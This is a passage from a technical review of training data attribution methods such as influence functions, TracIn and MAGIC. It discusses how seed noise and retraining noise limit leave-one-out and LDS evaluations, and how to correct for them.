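Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, also found that errors build up over long runs. They studied less compute-intensive methods that follow a recorded run, and compared the scores with the effect of removing an example from a single training step and replaying the recorded batches. The largest avoidable error came from formulas that assume plain gradient descent, although most large models use the AdamW optimiser. Correcting this for the older language model GPT-2 raised the correlation with retraining from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest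 learning rate they tried.

Most of the remaining error came from straight-line extrapolation. This error grew with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run, while differences due to hardware were relatively small. On MNIST, the corrected method reached a correlation of 0.79 at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ but only 0.21 at $10^{-3}$. Deng and colleagues didn't test MAGIC, which already accounts for the real optimiser but relies on the same kind of extrapolation.

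### Single examples and groups

Scores that are accurate for one run may be useless for another. Lee and colleagues found that rankings of training blocks correlated at 0.00 to 0.08 between seeds, and at −0.01 to 0.09 between windows with identical blocks but different batch sizes, optimisers or damping. Errors in MAGIC can't explain this, because it predicted retraining well in both the large-batch window (LDS of at least 0.90) and the window with a different optimiser (at least 0.84), yet their rankings correlated at just 0.01. If the correlation between seeds is 0.08, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that scores would have to be averaged over about 104 runs for two such averages to correlate at 0.9.

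Patterns by type of data did recur. Worked examples and single facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, and about equally overrepresented among the most harmful 5%. Both types moved the loss strongly, but in both directions. The average score of each type was small and changed sign between windows, so adding up the scores would not reliably predict the effect of leaving out a whole type.

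Lee and colleagues tested that directly by deleting each type in turn and training for eight passes through the remaining data, with three seeds. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems. It solved 126 without single facts, 139 without code and 144 without verbal procedures, compared with 148 after the removal of random data. This order matches how overrepresented each type was among the most helpful blocks, but four types would fall in the same order by chance one time in 24. Worked examples also share the format of the test, so deleting them may have kept the model from learning the format as well as the arithmetic.

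Grouping helped less with the tabular models in *From Behavior to Provenance*. The stability of influence scores rose only from 0.85 for single training tasks to 0.91 for groups of tasks that shared a feature, such as missing values or a misleading shortcut. (The paper's introduction gives 0.82 and 0.86 for what seems to be the same comparison.) Averaging hundreds of single scores should have removed nearly all the noise if their errors were independent. Either tasks in the same group share errors, or the groups differ too little in their true influence.

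The single-task rankings were far more stable than those of Lee and colleagues, probably because training used each of the 5,000 tasks about 24 times on average and because influence functions don't depend on when a task was used. The rankings also had some predictive value. Removing the top 5% of tasks lowered the average ROC-AUC, a measure of classification accuracy, by 0.013, compared with 0.002 for random tasks.

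Reinforcement learning adds another source of variation, because the model generates its own training data. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) rewarded a small language model for answering one nonsense word with another, then tested whether gradient similarity could identify the responses (rollouts) that contained the rewarded word. After a correction for fluency, the method ranked such a response above another response to the same prompt 49%, 62% and 63% of the time across three random seeds, where 50% is chance. When Nautiyal generated new responses from the second seed's saved model, its score fell from 62% to 53%, which is indistinguishable from chance.

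The result was therefore still noisy even with the trained model fixed. But Nautiyal had to score new responses because the training logs didn't contain the text of the original ones. An investigator who had kept the originals could avoid this source of noise.

### What would have happened without the example

Fixing the seed doesn't fully determine what the run would have been without an example. Suppose six training examples go through training in batches of two, in the order 3, 1 | 5, 2 | 6, 4, and an investigator wants to remove example 1. The result depends on how they do it:

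- Setting its loss to zero gives 3 | 5, 2 | 6, 4.
- Deleting it and closing the gap gives 3, 5 | 2, 6 | 4.
- Shuffling the remaining five examples with the same seed can give an entirely different order.

MAGIC removes a training example by setting its loss to zero, but the effect depends on how the program averages the loss. Dividing by the original batch size makes the first training step smaller, while averaging over the remaining examples doubles the weight of example 3. Batch normalisation rescales features using averages over the batch, so in networks that use it, an example with zero loss still affects the others. When training uses an example several times, MAGIC removes it every time, whereas Deng and colleagues remove it only once.

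Because training can magnify small disturbances, different ways of removing an example may give different answers for the same seed. The expected leave-one-out effect is less vulnerable because it doesn't depend on how individual runs are paired. Anyone who reports an effect for one fixed run should state how they removed the example, and preferably check that another reasonable way of removing it gives an effect with the same sign.

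The choice matters more when the model's behaviour affects its later training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* distinguishes between replaying the recorded data and letting the changed model collect new data. Both give the same attribution for a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning the two attributions can have opposite signs. Suppose a misleading reward makes a model worse at first but leads it to try a strategy from which it later learns a lot. Replaying the record without that reward keeps the data the model collected using the strategy, so the reward looks harmful. If the model instead collects new data without the reward, it may never try the strategy, in which case the reward helped.

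### Choosing a target for each use

| Use | Random choices | What to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining one output | Fixed to those of the deployed model's run | The effect of removing the example in that run |
| Cleaning data before retraining | Averaged over new runs | The expected effect of removing the whole set of suspect examples |
| Paying data owners | Fixed to pay for one model, averaged to pay for the data's general value | Each owner's share of the total improvement |
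| Auditing a training recipe | Varied across many runs | The change in the whole distribution, including rare failures |

Explaining one output requires the training code, the data order and usually saved checkpoints. People who download a finished model often have none of these, so their only remaining option is the further training that Wei and colleagues propose.

**Cleaning data** requires results that carry over to the next run, and the block rankings of Lee and colleagues don't. An engineer who retrains with the same seed and batches can still use results from the earlier run, although MAGIC's predictions are then reliable only for small removals. Another option is to choose data during the run. Deng and colleagues scored candidate examples by their predicted effect a few steps later, and on four tasks this worked at least as well as choosing data after a complete run and then retraining.

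**Paying data owners** raises a question of fairness as well as accuracy. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) objects that the usual Shapley value measures an example's average contribution to models trained on different subsets, not its contribution to the particular model that a company sells. It proposes instead to credit each example step by step during the actual run. One drawback is that the method needs the validation data before training starts, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out.

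Payments based on one run also depend on luck. The owner of example B would earn 21 if the company sold the model from run 1 but owe 11 if it sold the model from run 2. Two owners of identical data could receive different amounts because training used their copies at different times. A developer could also try several seeds and pick the one whose payments suit it best. Averaging over runs removes most of this luck, but it bases payments partly on models that nobody sold.

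**Auditing a training recipe** takes several runs, because one run can't show how often a problem occurs. In Nautiyal's experiment, the planted behaviour appeared on 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts in three runs with identical settings. Ilyas and Engstrom note that perfect single-run predictions, averaged over many seeds, would perfectly predict the average, but single-run predictions can't be recovered from the average. Averaging wouldn't remove MAGIC's extrapolation errors if they had the same sign in most runs. If block rankings varied as much as Lee and colleagues found, a reliable average would also take about 100 runs, each with three to five times the computation of ordinary training for every query.

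## Scoring attribution methods against noisy retraining

Researchers usually judge an attribution method by how well it predicts the results of retraining. Influence functions often do this badly, especially when researchers remove only one training example at a time. The method may be at fault, but the results may also be mostly noise, which no method can predict.

### The evidence that influence functions are fragile

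Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence functions with leave-one-out retraining on networks of increasing size. To save compute, they retrained from the finished model's weights (a warm start). They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and networks small enough to invert the exact Hessian. The predicted and actual effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and 0.51 without it. Correlations also fell as they added layers, and dropped from 0.82 to 0.56 when they widened a network from 8 units to 50.

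For larger networks, they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss. For each test image, they removed the 40 training images with the highest predicted influence one at a time, retraining without each. The table gives the Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay, from shallowest to deepest.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
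|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.82 | | |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Agreement tends to fall with depth. But a correlation computed from 40 pairs of unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so many differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance. Weight decay didn't always help. For the highest-loss image in CIFAR-10, VGG13 reached 0.73 without it.

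On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. However, they doubted their own ground truth. Training the model for two more passes on all the data lowered the loss on one of the test images by 0.679, and they point out that such changes can swamp the effect of removing one image. They suggest removing groups of images instead.

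Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times to see how much the random starting weights mattered. They found no significant effect of width or depth, and noted that Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical tests. The trends on Iris could therefore be accidents of a few runs, although this doesn't prove that network size has no effect. Regularised networks still did better, and agreement still dropped sharply for larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

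Epifano and colleagues suspect that the warm start is the cause. During retraining, the query's loss settled smoothly on Iris but fluctuated on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST network had left the minimum where retraining began. Influence functions rely on the network staying at that minimum.

### A different question

In 2022, Bae, Ng and colleagues, in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the disagreement with retraining into five parts:

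- **Warm-start gap:** retraining from scratch can reach a different minimum from retraining that starts at the finished weights.
- **Proximity gap:** damping holds the weights close to their old values, but real retraining doesn't.
- **Non-convergence gap:** if the original training stopped early, retraining changes the model simply by training it for longer.
- **Linearisation error:** influence functions extrapolate in a straight line from a tiny change in an example's weight.
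- **Solver error:** software only approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient.

They reserve the word "error" for linearisation and the solver, because the three gaps come from asking a different question. To show this, they built a new target that leaves the gaps out, the proximal Bregman response function. It is the set of weights $\theta$ that minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta,\theta_s)-\frac1n L(z_j;\theta)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2 .$$

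Here $\theta_s$ is the finished model's weights, $\gamma$ is the damping constant, and $D_i$ measures how far the prediction on training example $i$ has moved from the finished model's prediction. The formula raises the loss on $z_j$ while keeping the other predictions and the weights close to the finished model's.

Influence functions matched this target well. For a network with two hidden layers, their Pearson correlation was 0.97 with this target and 0.03 with leave-one-out retraining. Across five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, the Spearman correlations were between 0.52 and 0.99 for this target, and between −0.08 and 0.12 for retraining from scratch. Each Spearman correlation was computed from only 20 removed images, so those for retraining have a standard error of about 0.23 and don't rule out modest agreement.

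These results show that influence functions calculate a well-defined quantity fairly accurately. Bae and colleagues argue that this is enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples, but it still leaves unknown how deleting an example will change the next model. The warm-start gap also combines the difference between the two questions with any random divergence between runs. Bae and colleagues retrained from scratch with the original starting weights, but only once per removed image, so their results can't separate the two effects.

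### Influence that fades during training

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023), Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues examined five assumptions behind influence functions and TracIn, and found that they could drop four. The loss doesn't have to be convex, because a slightly changed loss still has a stationary point near the old one if the Hessian is invertible. If the Hessian isn't invertible, one can leave out the directions with hardly any curvature. Influence functions don't account for the path of training. TracIn does, but it leaves out the effect of a change in one step on every later step. The paper derives this missing term, which unrolled differentiation includes.

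They couldn't repair the assumption behind straight-line extrapolation, which is that a small change in an example's weight produces a similarly small change in the final model. Take two runs with the same starting weights and random choices, whose losses differ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ of extra weight on some examples. If $s_T$ is the sum of the learning rates over $T$ steps, the distance between the two sets of weights is at most

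$$C\varepsilon\, s_T\,\big(1+e^{2A s_T}\big),$$

where $C$ and $A$ are constants that depend on how sharply the losses and their gradients can change. An upper bound doesn't show that runs actually diverge this fast. But when Schioppa and colleagues measured the distance for the language model BERT and for an image classifier, it did grow exponentially.

Schioppa and colleagues then tested the effect on predictions. Starting from a saved model, they slightly reduced the weight of one training example, continued training with the same batches, and recorded the change in loss on 16 test examples. They did this for 32 training examples at a time. For BERT, influence scores predicted the changes well for the first few steps, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. For the image classifier, the correlation started much lower and also faded. They conclude that influence functions can predict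 changes in loss over only a limited number of training steps, and that testing them by retraining from scratch is a mistake.

That conclusion is too broad. MAGIC also extrapolates linearly, yet it predicted the results of whole training runs almost perfectly when Ilyas and Engstrom made training smooth. Ordinary influence functions can also predict average results. Vary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on random halves of its training data, with five seeds per half. EK-FAC influence functions, averaged over ten models, reached a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.464.

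### Method error or noise

Seed noise can't explain either the fading or the correlation of 0.51 on Iris without weight decay. The runs that showed the fading shared every random choice, and the Iris retraining started from fixed weights and used all the data at every step, so in both cases the method failed to predict a deterministic result.

A method can fail to predict the effect of removing an example on individual runs but still predict the average effect. If the removal changes different runs in unrelated ways, those differences may cancel when averaged over many seeds. A test on a single deterministic run therefore isolates the method's error for that run, but does not show whether the scores are also wrong about the expected effect.

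Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute the low leave-one-out correlations to noise. Removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution of trained models so little that detecting the change takes many runs. Even perfect predictions of this distribution would therefore correlate poorly with individual retrainings. They also report that common attribution methods can closely approximate the distribution of models retrained without one example.

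Nguyen and colleagues found that methods agreed better with leave-one-out on low-noise pairs, where the effect of a training example is consistent across runs, than on all pairs, but the agreement was still weak. If noise were the only problem, methods should do well on low-noise pairs, so this result points to method error as well. The evidence is imperfect because the test that selected the pairs had serious faults, and some of the selected effects may be noise.

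### How noise lowers the correlation

Telling the two causes apart requires knowing how much noise alone would lower the score. Vary and colleagues work this out for the LDS, which compares predictions with the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data.

Let $g(S)$ be a method's prediction for subset $S$, and let $F(S)$ be the expected output of a model trained on $S$. An evaluator who retrains with $R$ seeds and averages the outputs observes

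$$\bar f_R(S)=F(S)+\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\varepsilon_r(S).$$

The noise $\varepsilon_r$ averages to zero for every subset. If the retrained models and the attribution models use separate seeds, the noise therefore adds nothing to the covariance with the predictions:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(g,\bar f_R)=\mathrm{Cov}(g,F).$$

It does add to the variance of the outputs. Write $\sigma_F^2$ for the variance of $F(S)$ across subsets and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ for the variance of the noise. Averaging $R$ independent runs divides the noise variance by $R$, so

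$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar f_R)=\sigma_F^2+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{R}.$$

A Pearson correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. Let $\lambda=\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_F^2$ be the noise-to-signal ratio and $\rho$ the method's correlation with the noise-free outputs. Then

$$\rho_R=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,F)}{\sigma_g\sqrt{\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R}}=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

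Charles Spearman described the same effect in 1904 for any quantity measured with error. A perfect method has $\rho=1$, so the factor $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$ is the highest correlation any method can be expected to reach. This limit rises with the number of seeds per subset but doesn't depend on the number of subsets.

The table uses the median noise-to-signal ratio over the queries in three tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet, judging with BERT whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and modelling Wikipedia text with GPT-2 (WikiText-2).

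| Task | $\lambda$ | Ceiling with one seed | Ceiling with five seeds | Ceiling with twenty seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

CIFAR-10 is probably noisier because its networks start from random weights, while BERT and GPT-2 start from the same pretrained model in every run.

Retraining noise narrows the gap between good methods' scores. Two methods with true correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 on CIFAR-10 would score about 0.46 and 0.39 with five seeds, and 0.29 and 0.24 with one. For a single query, noise multiplies every method's expected score by the same factor, so it doesn't change their expected order. Averaging over queries could change the order if one method does best on queries with more noise and another on those with less. Scores from evaluations with different numbers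 of seeds aren't directly comparable.

The ceiling also helps to identify method error. On WikiText-2, EK-FAC scores 0.464 with five seeds and would score only about 0.48 without training noise. Almost all of the gap between 0.464 and 1 must therefore come from errors in attribution, including method noise and the assumption that the scores of individual examples add up.

### Why single examples are so much noisier

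A rough calculation shows why leave-one-out tests are much harder than the LDS. Suppose each training example $j$ adds a fixed amount $a_j$ to the expected output, and let $V_a$ be the variance of these amounts over the $n$ examples. Removing one example at a time gives expected outputs with variance $V_a$, while training on random halves of the data gives a variance of about $nV_a/4$.

For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, the signal is therefore about 12,500 times larger with random halves than with single images. If the training noise stayed the same, the noise-to-signal ratio for single images would be $3.43\times12{,}500\approx43{,}000$. A perfect method would then have a correlation of about 0.005 with leave-one-out effects measured from one retraining per image. Real effects don't simply add up, and models trained on all the data may be less noisy, but even if the ratio were a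 hundred times smaller, a perfect method's correlation would be only about 0.05.

Basu and colleagues got much higher correlations on CIFAR-10 because their test was easier in two ways. They used a warm start, which removes the variation from different starting weights, and they chose the 40 training images with the largest predicted effects. In tests that retrain from scratch on large datasets, correlations near zero provide almost no information about a method unless the evaluator averages over a very large number of runs.

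### Correcting the score

Vary and colleagues remove the effect of noise by estimating its variance and subtracting it. The attribution scores stay fixed throughout. For one query, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw $M$ random subsets and retrain on each with at least two seeds.
2. For each subset, calculate the average output $\bar f_m$ and the variance $s_m^2$ between seeds.
3. Average the $s_m^2$ over subsets to get the noise variance $\hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2$.
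4. Calculate the variance of the $\bar f_m$ across subsets and subtract $\hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. This leaves an estimate of the signal variance, $\hat\sigma_F^2$.
5. Divide the covariance between predictions and average outputs by $\hat\sigma_g\hat\sigma_F$, and limit the result to the range from −1 to 1. If an estimated variance is zero or negative, return zero.

Take four subsets with two seeds each. The outputs are invented.

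| Subset | Prediction | Output, seed 1 | Output, seed 2 | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

The ordinary correlation between predictions and average outputs is 0.8. The variance between seeds is 2 for every subset, so noise contributes $2/2=1$ to the variance of the averages. The total variance of the averages is 6.67, so the signal variance is 5.67. The corrected correlation is $0.8\times\sqrt{6.67/5.67}\approx0.87$.

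If the two outputs for each subset were 4 apart instead of 2, with the same averages, the correction would give 1.26, and the algorithm would return 1. With so few subsets, the estimate of the signal variance is very unreliable.

### How quickly the errors shrink

Without the correction, an evaluator with a budget of $N=MR$ retrainings faces a trade-off. More seeds per subset raise the noise ceiling, but they leave fewer subsets for estimating the correlation. Vary and colleagues prove that the typical error of the ordinary Pearson score is at most of the order

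$$\sqrt{\frac RN}+\frac{\lambda}{R}.$$

The square root is the sampling error from using $N/R$ subsets, and $\lambda/R$ is the bias from noise. The two terms balance when $R$ grows like $\lambda^{2/3}N^{1/3}$, and the error then shrinks like $N^{-1/3}$. With the correction, the number of seeds can stay at two, and the error shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes 1,000 times as many retrainings without the correction and 100 times as many with it. These rates hold for large budgets, assuming that the results for different subsets are independent and that extreme outputs are not too common.

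In the experiments, too, the uncorrected scores leveled off near the values the formula predicts as the budget grew, while the corrected scores kept improving. On CIFAR-10, corrected scores from two seeds had substantially less bias than uncorrected scores from twenty.

### How many retrainings the correction saves

Most published LDS values include training noise, often from evaluations with five seeds. To compare a new method with them, an evaluator can correct the score and then put back the amount of noise that five seeds would leave:

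$$\hat\rho_5=\frac{\hat\rho}{\sqrt{1+\hat\lambda/5}}.$$

Vary and colleagues tested this on models retrained with 40 seeds on each of 300 subsets for CIFAR-10, and with 20 seeds on each of 400 subsets for QNLI and WikiText-2. They repeatedly split the seeds in half, calculated a reference score from one half, and estimated that score from small samples of the other. The attribution methods included TRAK, EK-FAC, SOURCE and TracIn, though not every method was used on every task.

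Two seeds per subset with the reconstruction reached a typical error of about 0.01 in the average score with 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer retrainings than five seeds without it. Using two seeds instead of five on the same number of subsets would alone cut retrainings by a factor of 2.5, so where the reduction was larger, the reconstruction also needed fewer subsets.

The reference scores used different seeds but the same bank of subsets. The test therefore shows how well a small sample reproduces the score for the whole bank, but not how much that score would change with a new bank.

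### Forecasting larger ensembles

Method noise lowers the correlation in the same way as training noise. If $c$ is the noise-to-signal ratio of one attribution model, and an ensemble of $K$ models has a corrected correlation of $\rho_K$, the forecast for $E$ models is

$$\rho_E=\rho_K\sqrt{\frac{1+c/K}{1+c/E}}.$$

Vary and colleagues estimate $c$ from the differences between paired models' predictions. The shared signal cancels in each difference, so half the variance of the differences across subsets is the method noise. If $c=3$ and the correlation with two models is 0.30, the predicted correlation with ten models is 0.42.

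The forecast lets researchers judge whether a larger ensemble is worth the extra compute before training it. For TRAK, the forecast applies to an average of several separate scores, not to one score that combines the same models.

### From Pearson to Spearman

The derivation uses Pearson correlations, but the LDS uses Spearman correlations. If predictions and expected outputs follow a joint normal distribution, the two are related by

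$$\rho^{\text{Spearman}}=\frac6\pi\arcsin\!\Big(\frac{\rho^{\text{Pearson}}}{2}\Big).$$

A Pearson correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.483. Vary and colleagues checked 220 combinations of dataset, method, ensemble size and number of seeds. After they allowed for the limited number of subsets, the average score in every one was within 0.006 of the formula's prediction.

The outputs weren't always normally distributed. On WikiText-2, averaging over more seeds increased the departure from normality, so it probably comes from the expected outputs rather than the noise. The formula is therefore a good approximation on these tasks, but evaluators should check it on others.

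### Correcting for a small number of subsets

Spearman correlations calculated from few subsets are also too close to zero on average, even without any training noise. The size of this bias depends on Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs of subsets that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. For $M$ subsets, the expected result is

$$\rho^{\text{Spearman}}+\frac{3\,(\tau-\rho^{\text{Spearman}})}{M+1}.$$

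For normally distributed data with a Pearson correlation of 0.5, the true Spearman correlation is 0.483 and $\tau$ is 0.333. The average result is then 0.393 with four subsets, 0.469 with 32 and 0.478 with 96. Averaging over thousands of queries doesn't help, because the bias has the same direction for nearly all of them. Vary and colleagues remove it with a formula from 1948:

$$\hat\rho_{\text{unbiased}}=\frac{(M+1)\,\hat\rho-3\hat\tau}{M-2}.$$

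On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with this correction gave as accurate a score as 96 without it. With four subsets, the typical error was 3.2% relative to the score from all 300. The error is this small because the score is an average over 2,000 queries. For a single query, a Spearman correlation over four subsets can take only 11 values and is close to useless.

The test used 40 seeds per subset, so even four subsets required 160 retrained networks. It also used a TRAK ensemble of 100 models. With fewer seeds, an evaluator would also have to correct for training noise.

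### What the corrected score can't detect

The corrected score measures how well a method predicts the mean output, so a method that missed every change in the spread could still score 1. Detecting that failure requires a distributional version of the LDS.

The algorithm calculates the variance $s_m^2$ for each subset, which such a test needs, but then averages the variances across subsets. With two seeds, the individual variances would be of little use anyway, because for normally distributed outputs each has a standard error of about 141% of the true variance. With 40 seeds, the standard error is about 23%.

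The correction is also unstable when the signal is small, because it subtracts one noisy variance from another. For normally distributed outputs, the standard error of the estimated signal variance, as a fraction of its true value, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac2M}\,\sqrt{(1+t)^2+\frac{t^2}{R-1}},\qquad t=\frac\lambda R.$$

With 100 subsets and two seeds, the standard error is 45% of the signal variance for the median query on CIFAR-10. The estimate for one query is rough, so much of the precision comes from averaging over many queries. For single examples whose effects vary by a tenth as much as the noise, $\lambda$ is 100 and the standard error is about ten times the signal variance. The algorithm would then often return 0, 1 or −1.

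To prevent extreme results, Vary and colleagues never let the estimated signal variance fall below a quarter of the observed variance in their experiments. The correction can therefore at most double a correlation, and some attenuation remains whenever $\lambda/R$ is above 3. At $\lambda=100$, getting $\lambda/R$ below 3 would take at least 34 seeds per removed example. The correction makes the LDS more accurate on random halves of the data, but it isn't enough to fix leave-one-out tests.

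It also has nothing to remove when every retraining uses the same fixed seed, as in the tests of MAGIC.

### Why error bars over queries are too small

Evaluators often average the LDS over many queries and calculate the standard error as the standard deviation over queries divided by the square root of their number. This treats the scores as independent, but all the queries share the same subsets and retrained models. An unusual training run can shift many scores in the same direction, and the standard deviation over queries doesn't reflect a shift that all of them share.

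If the error for each of $Q$ queries has standard deviation $s$, and the errors for any two queries have correlation $r$, the standard error of the average is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1+(Q-1)\,r}{Q}}.$$

With 2,000 queries and $s=0.1$, the standard error would be 0.0022 if the queries' errors were independent. A correlation of just 0.003 between errors raises it to 0.0059. Adding more queries hardly helps, because the standard error can't fall below $s\sqrt r\approx0.0055$. The correlation is likely to be higher if the queries are similar, since the same training examples then affect many of them.

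Using more subsets and more retrained models reduces the shared error. An evaluator can measure this error by leaving out some of the subsets, recalculating the score over all queries, and seeing how much it changes. Vary and colleagues check their reconstructed scores this way, dividing the subsets into 20 groups and leaving out one group at a time. On WikiText-2, however, they reuse each seed for all subsets, so the results for different subsets may not be independent. In that case, leaving out subsets can miss error that comes from the seeds.
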